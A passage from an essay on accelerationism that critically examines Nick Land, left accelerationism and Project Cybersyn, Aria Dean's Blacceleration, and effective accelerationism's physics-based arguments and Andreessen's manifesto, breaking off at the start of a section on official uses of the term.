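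Readers disagree about whether Land's later positions were present from the start. According to Compact, Land never stopped being an accelerationist and only changed his mind about what stood in the way of acceleration. McKenzie Wark, in Verso's *On Nick Land*, refuses to read the later positions back into the early work, because a writer's thought can develop in more than one direction. Both could be right, since Land's hostility to anything that slows capital dates from the 1990s, but his claims about race do not follow from it.

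### The interviews of 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, a guest on Tucker Carlson's show named Land as a source of Silicon Valley's supposed wish to summon demons through AI. Land then debated the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz discussed Land on a podcast, and the magazine Spike described him as "suddenly everywhere". Land told Compact that he did not know how much influence he had in the technology industry and was not in regular contact with anyone there.

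Land told Sobchak that by demonic possession he means that our thoughts come from outside us and that nobody has a sealed inner self, which is a respectable philosophical position. But when she asked whether the "lemurs" of his Warwick days, spirits that haunt the living, were allegorical, he said they were not metaphors and were roughly "time-traveling AIs from the future".

In the interviews, Land neither promises that things will get better nor claims to have foreseen current politics, contrary to two common impressions of him. He told Sobchak that "the acceleration isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". Neoreactionaries had given up on voting before voters returned Donald Trump to office with several neoreactionary allies around him. Land said this had sent him "back to the drawing board".

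Some readers still fit Land into more familiar categories. *Nick Land, Accelerationism, and Techno-Occultism* (Muhammad, 2025) presents him as wanting to reboot society through collapse, which is closer to the militants' doctrine than to his own. Lê's *Unknown Lands*, the first book-length study of Land, may help correct such readings. The Paris End (2026) noticed a man in a hammer-and-sickle T-shirt at the book's Melbourne launch in May 2026, so Land's readers are evidently not all on the right.

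### In what sense Land is a nihilist

Land holds a form of existential nihilism about human purposes. He thinks that the process driving history happens regardless of what we value, and that nothing we value will last. He goes further than Camus because he expects something to replace human beings altogether.

Land is not consistently a moral nihilist, because he has preferences and argues for them. He says he likes liberalism and loves Deleuze and Guattari "insofar as" they are accelerationists. He seems to value intelligence and growth whether they occur in humans or elsewhere, which can be frightening but is different from believing that nothing has value.

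Land is not a political nihilist in Crosby's sense either, since he has written at length about what should replace democracy. He does worse on the conduct test. Nechayev at least claimed to want the happiness of the masses. Land makes no such claim in his 2017 essay, so no amount of suffering could count as a reason to slow down. However, he does not ask anyone to hurt people in the essay, and his advice there amounts to staying out of capital's way.

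Land's recent talk of providence makes even the existential label harder to defend. He now says history has a direction that nobody can disrupt, and he told Dugin it would be heresy to think God's plan could go wrong. In Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment*, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek calls accelerationism "far too optimistic" for this reason, since a fixed end to history, even a horrifying one, would give a point to everything that happened on the way.

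## Left accelerationism, Blacceleration and "the worse, the better"

Nick Land thinks nobody can steer capitalism, but the political theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams thought somebody had to try. They set out how in the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics*, which the website Critical Legal Thinking published in May 2013.

Srnicek and Williams share Land's enthusiasm for technology but accuse him of confusing speed with acceleration. They think capitalism moves fast only within fixed limits. They complain that the promise of space travel has given way to "marginally better consumer gadgetry" and patent fights between companies, though this was easier to argue in 2013, before a decade of rapid progress in AI. They also restore the half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory that Land left out, that capitalism revives old social forms even as it breaks others down. Their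 example is Thatcher and Reagan, who combined deregulated markets with Victorian family values.

Acceleration in their sense has to be "navigational", meaning that people explore what technology can do and choose where to take it. *A Marxist heresy?* objects that speeding up and steering are different things, and that the manifesto's key term is "repurposing". This seems right, because redirecting technology may be sensible but doesn't require speeding anything up.

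### Folk politics

Srnicek and Williams direct much of their criticism at other leftists. They use the term "folk politics" for a style of activism that The Disorder of Things' *Pyrrhic Victories* (2015) summarises as horizontal, local, consensual and prefigurative. Its activists do without leaders, decide by consensus and try to live now as they want everyone to live later. The usual example is the Occupy camps of 2011, with their general assemblies and refusal to issue a list of demands. Turner, in *On Accelerationism*, reports that Srnicek and Williams trace the style to the late 1960s and early 1970s, and blame it for the failure of both the 1990s anti-globalisation protests and Occupy.

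They object mainly that these methods do not work on a large scale. An assembly that can run a soup kitchen still cannot change a central bank's interest rate or an international supply chain. They also suspect that some activists march mostly to feel that they have done something. They call for an "ecology of organisations" using different tactics, including protest.

In *accelerationism without accelerationism*, Shaviro (2015) finds the argument irrefutable but the label "folk politics" condescending. The label copies "folk psychology", a term philosophers of mind use for common-sense beliefs about how people think, which some of them regard as false. It therefore implies that a local campaign is a delusion, when it may only be incomplete.

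The alternative also has dangers. Srnicek and Williams write that secrecy, hierarchy and exclusion "all have their place" in politics, and that real democracy is defined by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or discussion. A government that believed it was delivering self-mastery could use this to justify postponing an election. Srnicek and Williams say that any central authority must be under collective control, but they don't explain how people would remove it.

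### What they would keep, and Project Cybersyn

Srnicek and Williams would keep most of what capitalism has built, including its networks for production, finance and logistics, and its tools for analysing data and modelling an economy. They call this infrastructure "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism". A supermarket chain, for example, already predicts how much bread people in each town will want on Friday, and a public body could use the same software to feed people whether or not they can pay.

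But the same software may also time the warehouse staff to the second, which makes Marx's distinction between a machine and its capitalist use hard to apply. Srnicek and Williams admit that existing systems are "biased towards capitalist social relations" and reply that people can reprogram them. This may be true of the software, but Fillip's *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* adds that when Srnicek and Williams complain about gadgets, they overlook the difference between the people who make the gadgets and the people who buy them. A new owner could change a phone's operating system much more easily than the work of assembling the phone.

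Their favourite precedent is Project Cybersyn. The British management theorist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team built it between 1971 and 1973 for Salvador Allende's socialist government, which had nationalised much of Chile's industry. Factories sent production figures to Santiago by telex, and a computer flagged any that looked abnormal. The factory had some time to fix the problem before the system alerted anyone higher up. When truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find open roads and direct the trucks they still had.

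Cybersyn appeals to Srnicek and Williams because it combined advanced computing and economic modelling with what they describe as a democratic platform. It suggests that an economy can be planned without a ministry sending out orders. They also cite Soviet economists who tried to plan with computers and linear programming in the 1950s and 1960s. They concede that both experiments failed and blame the political and technological constraints of the time.

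This excuse is more convincing for Chile than for the Soviet Union. The army overthrew Allende in September 1973, so no one learned whether Cybersyn could run an economy in peacetime. Soviet planners had decades to work and the backing of a powerful state, but ministries were reluctant to share control of their own data. A future planner would meet the same reluctance even with better computers.

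### Dropping the word

Srnicek and Williams expanded the manifesto into *Inventing the Future* (2015), which hardly uses the word "accelerationism". In an endnote that Shaviro quotes, they blame "the miasma of competing understandings" around the term and say they have not given up its principles as they understand them. According to the page on *Inventing the Future* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Srnicek later called the word "too popularised" and added that "we don't just want everything to go faster, anyway." Fisher thought they had dropped the word because people kept assuming they wanted to make capitalism worse to provoke a revolution.

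The book makes four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. Only automation would speed anything up, and its purpose is to let people work less. Shaviro finds the programme "downright moderate and reasonable" without the manifesto's rhetoric, though he thinks carrying it out would take us beyond capitalism as it now exists.

Srnicek and Williams hope to get there by copying the Mont Pelerin Society, a circle of free-market intellectuals who spent decades after the Second World War preparing ideas that governments took up around 1980. Shaviro doubts that the left can repeat this, since rich people funded the free-marketeers.

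Janis, in *The Future is the Past*, attacks Srnicek and Williams from further left. She argues that three of their four demands would require nationalising industry, which she says owners would never allow peacefully, and accuses them of reviving Bernstein's belief in gradual reform. She cites the capital flight that hit France's socialist government in the 1980s after fairly modest changes. Capital flight is a serious problem for full automation under public control and for a generous basic income. It is less of a problem for shortening the working week, which parliaments have already done more than once.

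### Land's reply, tested on the internet

In 2017 Land told the *Guardian* that the idea that anyone can separate self-propelling technology from capitalism was "a deep theoretical error". In an essay that year, he called the left accelerationists' programme "a new Leninism without the NEP". Under the NEP, the New Economic Policy of 1921, Lenin let private trade return to Soviet Russia, so Land presumably means that even Lenin found he needed markets.

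The internet is a good test of this claim because much of its early growth happened outside markets. The Pentagon paid for the first network, which started in 1969. From the mid-1980s, the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, funded the main American network and barred most commercial traffic from it. The number of computers on the internet rose from about 2,000 in 1985 to more than 700,000 at the start of 1992. Each university that joined gave the next one more reason to join. This is the kind of runaway loop Land describes, though nobody ran the main network for profit.

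Land could answer, correctly, that private companies made the computers and that the internet grew far larger once the government allowed commercial use. These facts suggest that markets helped this technology, especially in reaching most of the world, but not that it depended on them at every stage. The Soviet Union is better evidence for him. It put the first satellite into orbit and then fell behind in computing, so one planned economy could produce a great invention but struggled to keep inventing across many fields.

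Land could also fall back on defining capital as whatever feeds acceleration, which would include the Science Foundation's network. Srnicek and Williams could let him use the word that way, because a publicly owned network that grows quickly and makes no profit is close to what they want.

### Who said "the worse, the better"?

Fisher thought people were reading an old doctrine into left accelerationism. It holds that radicals should make conditions worse, or at least welcome their getting worse, because misery will bring revolution. Williams opens his 2013 e-flux essay *Escape Velocities* by saying that Land took this strategy, which Noys had attributed to the French theorists of the 1970s, to "new heights of sick perversity".

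Armen Avanessian and Maya Kronic, who edited *#Accelerate* together, disagree about whether aggravating contradictions is part of accelerationism. Avanessian has said that all accelerationist thought rests on the view that one must counter contradictions "by their own aggravation". Kronic, who edited the book as Robin Mackay, called the acceleration of contradictions a misconception in a 2014 interview and said that no accelerationist author had advocated it. In their joint introduction, quoted by Monoskop, they had agreed on the milder idea of countering capitalism's contradictions with a "progressive attitude towards its constituent elements".

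Part of the disagreement may be about wording, because aggravating a contradiction does not have to make anyone's life worse. People who share software freely aggravate the conflict between cheap copying and private ownership, and most users benefit. Avanessian's phrase could describe both this and cutting unemployment benefits in the hope of provoking a riot.

Kronic is right about the most prominent authors. The 2013 manifesto doesn't ask anyone to increase suffering, and Land has no interest in a workers' revolution. But "no accelerationist author" goes too far. In *No Speed Limit*, a sympathetic book, Shaviro describes the hope behind accelerationism as exacerbating present conditions until we can "make them explode". Williams himself, in an October 2008 blog post, described a "weak" accelerationism that would speed up capitalism to create the conditions for something like a communist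 revolution, though he seems to have preferred a "strong" version that would dissolve the human subject altogether. If Marx counts as an accelerationist, his vote for free trade is the clearest counterexample.

### Žižek's vote and the premises behind it

In November 2016, shortly before the American presidential election, the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek told Channel 4 News that he would vote for Donald Trump if he were American. He said Trump horrified him, but he thought a Trump victory would shake up a stagnant system and force both major parties to rethink what they stood for. Several commentators called this accelerationist.

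For a strategy like this to work, all of the following need to be true:

1. The action makes conditions worse in a way that weakens the existing order.
2. People blame the order for their troubles, and not immigrants, each other or the radicals.
3. They still have enough time, money and freedom to organise.
4. The order cannot save itself by adapting or by force.
5. Whoever wins builds something better, and soon enough to justify the harm.

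The first claim is often true, since a bad government can discredit a system. The others proved false in Germany. By 1932 about six million Germans were out of work, and the Communist vote had grown, but the Nazi vote had grown much more. Some Communists expected Hitler to ruin himself quickly and clear their way to power. Within months of taking office, he had crushed their party and put thousands of its members in camps.

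The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis also weakened the fourth premise. *No Speed Limit* recounts how the American government rescued the big banks, which went back to the practices that had caused the crash. Shaviro concludes that crises now help capitalism to renew itself, which counts heavily against the hope of making it explode. In a passage quoted by Xenogothic, Deleuze and Guattari had already made the similar claim that no social machine has ever died of its contradictions, because such machines feed on them.

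Land rejects the strategy too. In an interview that Janis quotes, he tells "crazy youngsters" that social chaos is a bad basis for acceleration because "It produces a reaction that will win." His examples are Nixon putting down the hippies and the Thermidorian reaction ending the radical phase of the French Revolution. His claim that order always wins may be too strong, but radicals who relied on chaos have often lost.

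The best case for the doctrine is Russia in 1917, where war and hunger brought down the monarchy and then the government that replaced it. But the Bolsheviks had not caused the war, and they won support by promising peace, land and bread. A party that aimed to make workers hungrier could hardly campaign on that, and would lose their trust if they found out. Eurozine's *Apocalypse, tendency, crisis* similarly criticises several theorists of the 2008 crisis, questioning whether Marx's remark that history advances by its bad side means that worse conditions produce better results.

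Žižek's prediction had some basis. The Democratic Socialists of America grew roughly tenfold in the years after Trump won, though nobody can know how much it would have grown under Hillary Clinton. But the Democrats then nominated Joe Biden, who had entered the Senate in 1973, and in 2024 voters brought Trump back. The political awakening Žižek predicted had, at best, half arrived. Meanwhile, three justices Trump had appointed helped the Supreme Court end the constitutional right to abortion, which harmed women in Texas who needed one. Žižek was not a nihilist, because he hoped for something better, but he was willing to risk a great deal of other people's welfare on premises with a poor record.

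### Aria Dean and the inhuman subject

In his 2008 posts, Williams also asked who could bring capitalism down. He thought ordinary humanism was too weak for the job and wanted a "radically inhuman" subject. Fisher asked him what sort of collective agent that could be. In *Notes on Blacceleration* (2017), Aria Dean, the artist who later interviewed Wilderson, argues that the enslaved African had for centuries been the inhuman subject that accelerationists were looking for.

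Her argument depends on racial capitalism, Cedric Robinson's idea that one cannot explain how capitalism developed without race, because black slave labour supported the Atlantic economy from the start. Marx's worker sells labour-power to someone who owns capital, whereas the slave, Dean points out, was capital, which people bought, sold and speculated on. One of her illustrations shows the massacre on the British slave ship *Zong* in 1781, when the crew threw more than 130 Africans into the sea. The ship's owners then claimed insurance for the dead as lost cargo.

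For Dean, this undermines the choice other accelerationists think they have to make between capital and the human. Land sides with capital, while Srnicek and Williams put a human subject, recognisably the old working class, back at the centre. But someone who is both a person and a piece of capital doesn't belong on either side. In a sentence Dean uses as an epigraph, Land predicts that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", which had already happened to millions of people. Dean also thinks Srnicek and Williams have "put the mask back on the villain", because capitalism itself produced the idea of the human they want to defend.

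Dean insists that she is offering neither a critique of accelerationism from the standpoint of black studies nor a "black accelerationism." *Notes Blacceleration II*, La Casa Encendida's notice for a related talk, repeats both denials and adds that if you lie down with dogs you might rise with fleas.

The essay is mostly critique, despite the denials. Dean writes that accelerationism is "always already out of gas" as long as it ignores what set capital moving, and she talks of diagnosing its symptoms. The critique is also immanent, like Marx's attack on the free-traders. Accelerationists say they want to leave the human behind, and Dean shows that they have overlooked the people slavery had already excluded from that category.

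It is harder to call the essay accelerationism. Dean says that blackness is "always already accelerationist", and she admires Busta Rhymes's apocalyptic albums for making a black man both the agent of the world's end and its heir. But she doesn't ask anyone to speed up capitalism, technology or anti-black violence. Accelerationism usually means wanting a process to go faster, and by that definition the essay is only a sympathetic critique. It is also accelerationism only if sharing the accelerationists' hostility to humanism and their interest in the end of the world, as Dean does, is enough.

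The argument has two weaknesses. Dean relies on Robinson and Wilderson together, although Wilderson denies that production explains the slave's condition.

The more serious problem is that "inhuman" has two meanings. Land looks forward to an intelligence that exceeds human powers, whereas slaveholders denied human standing to people who had ordinary human powers and used them to run away, raise children and organise revolts. So a slave was not an early example of what Land expects, though both fall outside what Europeans called "human". Dean cites the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that European men constructed that category for themselves. But Wynter calls her own project "counterhumanism", and the fairer account of the human it seeks is much closer to what Fanon asked for than to anything in Land.

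## Effective accelerationism

Unlike Sylvia Wynter, the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) care little whether future intelligent beings are human. They expect free markets to produce those beings sooner if governments do not intervene.

Know Your Meme traces the name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when one of a group of friends tweeted, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys". The group included the pseudonymous users Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, and The New Atlantis says e/acc is clearer about opposing such people than about what it wants.

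Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In a December 2023 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon says he opened the account to try out ideas without having to answer for everything he said. Around the start of 2022, he saw pessimism about technology spreading online and decided to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". He co-founded the chip company Extropic in June 2022, according to *Extropic gets US$75M from U.S. government for more efficient chips* (Hemmadi, 2026). *Forbes* revealed his identity shortly before the interview, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. Bayeslord, who wrote the first manifesto with him, was still anonymous, and Verdon hoped that would last "forever".

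### The argument from physics

The founders' fullest early statement of their reasoning is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord published on 10 July 2022. It is a long list of points, many of them in the vocabulary of physics and machine learning, but the main argument is fairly short:

1. Matter tends towards forms that capture more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turn it into more entropy, which is roughly energy too spread out to use.
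2. Life is one of these forms, and so are intelligence and capitalism.
3. Competition finds and uses energy better than central control does.
4. People should follow the "will of the universe", its bias towards bigger and cleverer civilisations.
5. So people should let markets develop technology, and help them to do it faster.

The first three premises describe how things work, and the fourth turns the description into advice.

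### What England's results show

The first premise comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls the process dissipative adaptation. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds no mistake in England's derivation but concludes that e/acc cannot use it.

England starts from a result that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. It compares how likely a process is with how likely the same process is to run backwards:

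probability forwards ÷ probability backwards = e^(entropy produced)

When friction stops a billiard ball, its energy ends up as heat in the cloth. The atoms of the cloth could all happen to push the same way and send the ball back, but nobody will ever see it. For a ball carrying two joules at room temperature, the odds against it are about e to the power of 500 billion billion.

England extends this to a choice between two possible outcomes for the same system. Which is likelier depends on how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily it could reverse, how consistent the heat loss is across the different routes to it, and how much energy the system dissipates on the way. E/acc is interested in the last of these. More dissipation makes an outcome likelier if the other three factors are equal, but often they are not. Suppose dissipation adds 3 to the exponent that sets the odds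 of a living pond over a dead one, and the other factors together subtract 5. The exponent is then −2, so the dead pond is about seven times as likely. Jezos and bayeslord consider only dissipation. England had warned in 2015 that the reality was more complicated than his simple account.

His derivation also applies only to systems with a continuing outside supply of usable energy, such as a puddle occasionally struck by lightning. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no such supply, so the result does not imply that it tends toward any particular future.

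Sunlight that falls on bare rock turns into heat and radiates back into space without life, so e/acc's argument has trouble even if a defender limits it to the Earth, which the Sun does supply with energy. A forest absorbs more sunlight than pale sand, but so does a field of black lava. Mercury receives roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth and, as the LessWrong post points out, has no life. Whether a planet develops life depends on its chemistry, so predicting it requires studying that chemistry.

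Verdon has a better reply in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. A person gives off far more heat than a rock of the same mass, and living things seek out stores of energy that would otherwise sit unused, such as coal and uranium. This suggests that a growing civilisation would speed up dissipation, but it cannot explain how life began, because people did not deliberately split uranium until the twentieth century.

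Dissipation is a strange goal, because pursuing it would give little reason to build cities. According to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, throwing nutrients into a black hole left by a dead star produces more entropy than bacteria could by eating them, however long they kept dividing.

Jezos and bayeslord could say that they never wanted entropy for its own sake. They start with entropy, but when they describe the "will of the universe" they want civilisation to convert energy into "utility". These are different goals. A draughty house dissipates more energy than an insulated one but is less useful to the people living in it. Verdon's own company is trying to make chips that do the same work with less power. He would presumably say that more efficient computation lets civilisation do more of it, which is reasonable, but then he values computation rather than energy dissipation,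 and England's equation has no term for computation.

### Capitalism as a form of intelligence

The second premise is easy to accept for living things, which survive by capturing energy. Jezos and bayeslord extend it to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms". In their account, these compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources go to whichever are useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and credit Land with the idea in a footnote.

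Markets process information in a way that resembles thinking. If frost ruins the Brazilian coffee crop, the price rises and people in Leeds drink less coffee without knowing anything about the frost. But a market responds to what people can pay. A cure for baldness may attract more research money than a cure for a disease of poor farmers, though it is hard to believe the baldness cure is more useful to civilisation.

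Verdon seems untroubled by this. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying he is "for billionaires" because their wealth is "kind of proof-of-stake voting". Proof of stake is a cryptocurrency system that gives people who hold more coins more say over the shared record, so a farmer with nothing to stake would have no say.

The premise is also hard to use against governments. If states are meta-organisms too, the same process produced the stock exchange, the tax office and the medicines regulator. Jezos and bayeslord need a further reason to think that the market expresses the universe's tendency and the regulator obstructs it.

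### Fisher's theorem

Jezos and bayeslord argue that competition adapts and central control does not. In their view, regulators rely on simple models of a society that is too complicated to predict. Regulators see only part of what is going on, and information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. An error at the top affects everyone below. Regulators also try to make things uniform so that they are easier to control. Jezos and bayeslord think this habit is the most harmful, and they cite a theorem in genetics to support the claim.

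R. A. Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist, published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. It links how much fitness varies within a population to how fast the population's average fitness rises. Fitness here means the number of offspring an individual leaves.

A hypothetical population of 300 organisms that reproduce once and then die has 100 organisms of each of three types, with fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Offspring inherit their parent's fitness exactly. Average fitness starts at 1. The next generation has 50, 100 and 150 organisms of these types, so the fittest type makes up half the population and average fitness rises to about 1.17. The increase of about 0.17 equals the initial variance in fitness, (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 3, divided by the initial average.

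| Generation | Fitness 0.5 | Fitness 1 | Fitness 1.5 | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 225 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 5,767 | 1.49 |

If all 300 had a fitness of 1, every generation would have 100 of each type and the average would never change. So Jezos and bayeslord are right that selection cannot improve a population without variety.

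But fitness in this calculation measures only how many copies a type makes, not whether the type is good. The type with a fitness of 1.5 could be a better strain of wheat or a more infectious strain of measles, and in a tumour it is the fastest-dividing cells. Among companies, it could be the one that makes the best hearing aid or the one that is best at getting teenagers to gamble.

The table is also awkward for the argument that markets should be left alone. Variance falls as selection goes on, because the winners crowd out everyone else, and by the tenth generation the average has almost stopped rising. New firms add variety to an economy as mutation does in nature, but a dominant firm can buy them or undercut them until they close. One of the usual remedies is a competition regulator. Verdon also doesn't want a few large companies to control AI. He suspects, often with good reason, that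 incumbents welcome safety rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. Google could easily pay for a licence that costs ten million dollars, but the same fee would put a start-up out of business. This is an argument against rules that small firms cannot afford to follow, and it supports rules that keep markets open.

The most important assumption for AI in this example is unstated: the type with fitness 0.5 does no harm to the others when it fails. Most business failures are roughly like this. A bakery that makes bad bread goes bankrupt, and its customers buy bread elsewhere. But a laboratory that lets an engineered virus escape may also kill its competitors and their customers. People who worry about advanced AI think it is more like the virus. If they are right, trying many things at once and keeping what works is a bad method, because one failure may leave no survivors. A single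 regulator can also make a mistake that hurts everyone, such as banning a vaccine that works. Which danger is greater depends on the technology and can't be determined by a theorem about average fitness.

### From what happens to what ought to happen

The fourth premise is that people should side with the universe. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates this with infant death, which nature favoured for most of history and which people fought anyway. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

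It is also unclear why anyone needs to campaign for growth if the universe already favours it. The LessWrong post says that a person thrown out of an aeroplane does not get to decide whether to obey gravity. If the bias towards growth is like gravity, campaigning for it is pointless, but if people can resist it, they can reasonably ask why they shouldn't. Land's account of politics has the same difficulty.

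Supporters of e/acc have tried at least three replies. One is that values evolve, so the surviving values will be those that help their holders to grow. This may be true as a forecast. Predictably, the Shakers, a celibate American religious community, have almost died out, but that has no bearing on whether they were right about God or how to live.

Another claim is that belief in a good future helps to bring it about. Verdon calls pessimism "hyperstitious", borrowing Land's word for ideas that help make themselves real. Confidence may help a company raise money, but it probably does not make AI safe, just as it would not repair a cracked bridge.

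The most persuasive reply barely mentions physics. Verdon says that people cooperate more when an economy is growing, because when it shrinks they have to fight over what is left. Growth has also done enormous good. Two centuries ago about four in ten children died before they were five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. Most people would accept this as a strong reason to want more technology, even though much of the improvement came from public sewers and state vaccination campaigns. But this argument makes human welfare the goal and growth the means. If some kind of growth began to kill children, by the same reasoning we should stop it, regardless of any physical tendency toward growth.

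### How much of it is Land

Jezos and bayeslord took from Land the idea that capitalism thinks, and they also look forward to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase from his essay "Meltdown". They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", meaning they do not mind whether minds run on brains or on chips. They expect consciousness to move into machines so that it can spread to the stars, and they say that attachment to the human form will one day look as silly as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Lê describes Land's lifelong motive in almost the same terms.

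The comparison with astronomy is weaker than it sounds, because Copernicus gave nobody a reason to care less about the Earth. Similarly, a father can know that the universe does not revolve around his daughter and still object to replacing her with something more efficient.

Jezos and bayeslord add that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had been afraid of what might come after it. This is true, and we can be glad of it, but it did not benefit the Neanderthals. They also say we need not worry about "zombie" machines, which would be intelligent without being conscious, because conscious minds will have the evolutionary advantage. They give no evidence for this. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. If consciousness turned out to use resources without giving any advantage, the competition that Jezos and bayeslord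 trust would eliminate it, although they want it to spread.

E/acc differs from Land on what people can do and whether they will like the result. Land denies that acceleration is progress. Verdon says that by the laws of physics "the future is going to be better and grander statistically", and that people have the agency to make it so. According to Studio Dirt, one of the movement's early manifestos called for "systems of stewardship" to ensure that consciousness survives in whatever form. Land would have little patience with stewardship, although he has expressed support for the movement.

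E/acc is more attractive than Land's doctrine but probably less consistent. Verdon promises that acceleration will be good, but he bases this mainly on equations that include no measure of what is good. Land makes no such promise, so he can admit that the process may be terrible for us without contradicting himself.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist of Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) notes that Andreessen has called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism". The manifesto's list of patron saints also includes Bayeslord and Nick Land.

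Andreessen agrees with e/acc on most practical matters. He calls himself an accelerationist, wants far more energy and intelligence, and credits Land with the idea of a "techno-capital machine" in which markets and inventions drive each other upwards. His list of enemies includes existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle, by which he means the rule that nobody should release a technology before showing that it is safe.

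Andreessen's reasons are different. He says that the machine serves people and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". He wants the human population to grow to fifty billion and beyond, and to settle other planets. He relies much more on economic history than on thermodynamics. For instance, he cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create, while everyone else gets the rest. The estimate is good evidence that people usually gain from inventions they don't own, but it is an average, and some inventions harm people, as leaded petrol harmed children who grew up near roads.

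An economy run almost entirely by AI systems might double in size every two years and spread across the solar system, yet need no human workers and gradually price them out of land and food. This could count as a triumph by the standard of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, provided the machines were conscious, but it would be a catastrophe by Andreessen's. As long as growth and human welfare go together, as they mostly have, supporters of the two views can recommend the same policies without discovering how much they disagree.

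Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and that this is "a form of murder". He is right that delay can lead to deaths, but he doesn't count the deaths it could prevent. Suppose new medicines from AI would save 10,000 people a year, so that a year's delay would mean 10,000 more deaths. If a year of extra testing also lowered by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would kill two million people, it would save 20,000 lives on average, and the delay would be worth it. If the accident were smaller or the testing less useful, it might not be.

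### Whether e/acc is nihilist

E/acc is nearly the opposite of existential nihilism, since it gives the universe a purpose and offers everyone a part in it. In a post quoted by Reason, Verdon describes his side as building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". This is partly a joke, but Jezos and bayeslord also write in earnest of "having faith" in the process of adaptation. E/acc isn't moral nihilism either, because its supporters think that growth is good and that obstructing it is wrong. They also don't want to tear down institutions without replacing them. Nietzsche might still have classed e/acc, like socialism, as an incomplete form of nihilism.

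E/acc is better judged by what its supporters would refuse to do for the sake of growth. Fortune reports that Verdon and others regard rapid technological progress "at nearly any cost" as the only ethical course. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sets no limits. On its premises, as on Land's, no amount of human suffering would count as a reason to slow down. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects to this, accusing the movement of "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative framed as inevitable". "Authoritarianism" seems the wrong word for people who want governments to do less, but the complaint about dignity is fair when applied to the founding text. In practice, Verdon posts jokes, argues on podcasts and runs a business, none of which resembles Nechayev's programme of destruction.

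Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* gives less attention to the philosophy, calling it a "thin philosophical veneer" on what the technology industry wanted anyway. E/acc does suit people who sell chips or invest in AI companies, but that does not make it false, just as Afro-pessimism is not made false by benefiting the academics who teach it. Their interest is still a good reason to look hard at the weakest step in the argument, the instruction to follow the universe.

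### The founders in late 2026

Verdon still defends e/acc in public. He explains the physics behind it and argues against a pause in AI development in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Hsu recorded for the documentary *Machine God*. In March 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Buterin supports "d/acc" (defensive or decentralized acceleration), a more cautious approach. According to a16z crypto, the branch of Andreessen's firm that hosted the debate, Buterin fears that power will become concentrated and that people will lose control of AI. They discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration at all, the question that divided Land from Srnicek and Williams.

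Most news about Verdon in 2026 has come from Extropic, where he is chief executive. The company makes chips that use the random jitter of electrons to draw samples from a probability distribution, which takes ordinary chips a lot of calculation. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), published in September, describes systems similar to language models that are designed for these chips, and reports energy savings of more than a hundredfold over standard AI processors.

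On 29 July 2026 the US Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent to give Extropic up to $75 million under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises the American semiconductor industry. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* states that the government will take a minority stake in each company in return. The letter is not binding, and the department still has to approve the final award. Verdon said he was "proud to partner with the Trump Administration".

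Four years earlier he had written that the best way to proceed was to let the free market find uses for a new technology. A founder can take a subsidy he would not have designed, as most of his competitors would. But Extropic (2026) defends the arrangement on principle, pointing out that federal programmes were the first large customers for integrated circuits and that Silicon Valley grew out of such partnerships. The history is sound, but it is difficult to fit into a theory in which officials mostly get in the way, and the early internet is much the same objection to Land.

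## "Accelerationist" and "nihilistic" as official labels for violence

Fifteen months before the US government offered Extropic a subsidy, its Justice Department announced the arrest of two men accused of leading an online network that abuses children, and said the network's "accelerationist goals" included social unrest and the downfall of the current world order. Australian officials use the word in a similar way. Lê recounts an August 2024 interview in which Mike Burgess, head of the security agency ASIO, had to explain what an accelerationist was. Burgess described neo-Nazis who want the present order to fall so that what they regard as the rightful one can return.

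### How the far right came to the word

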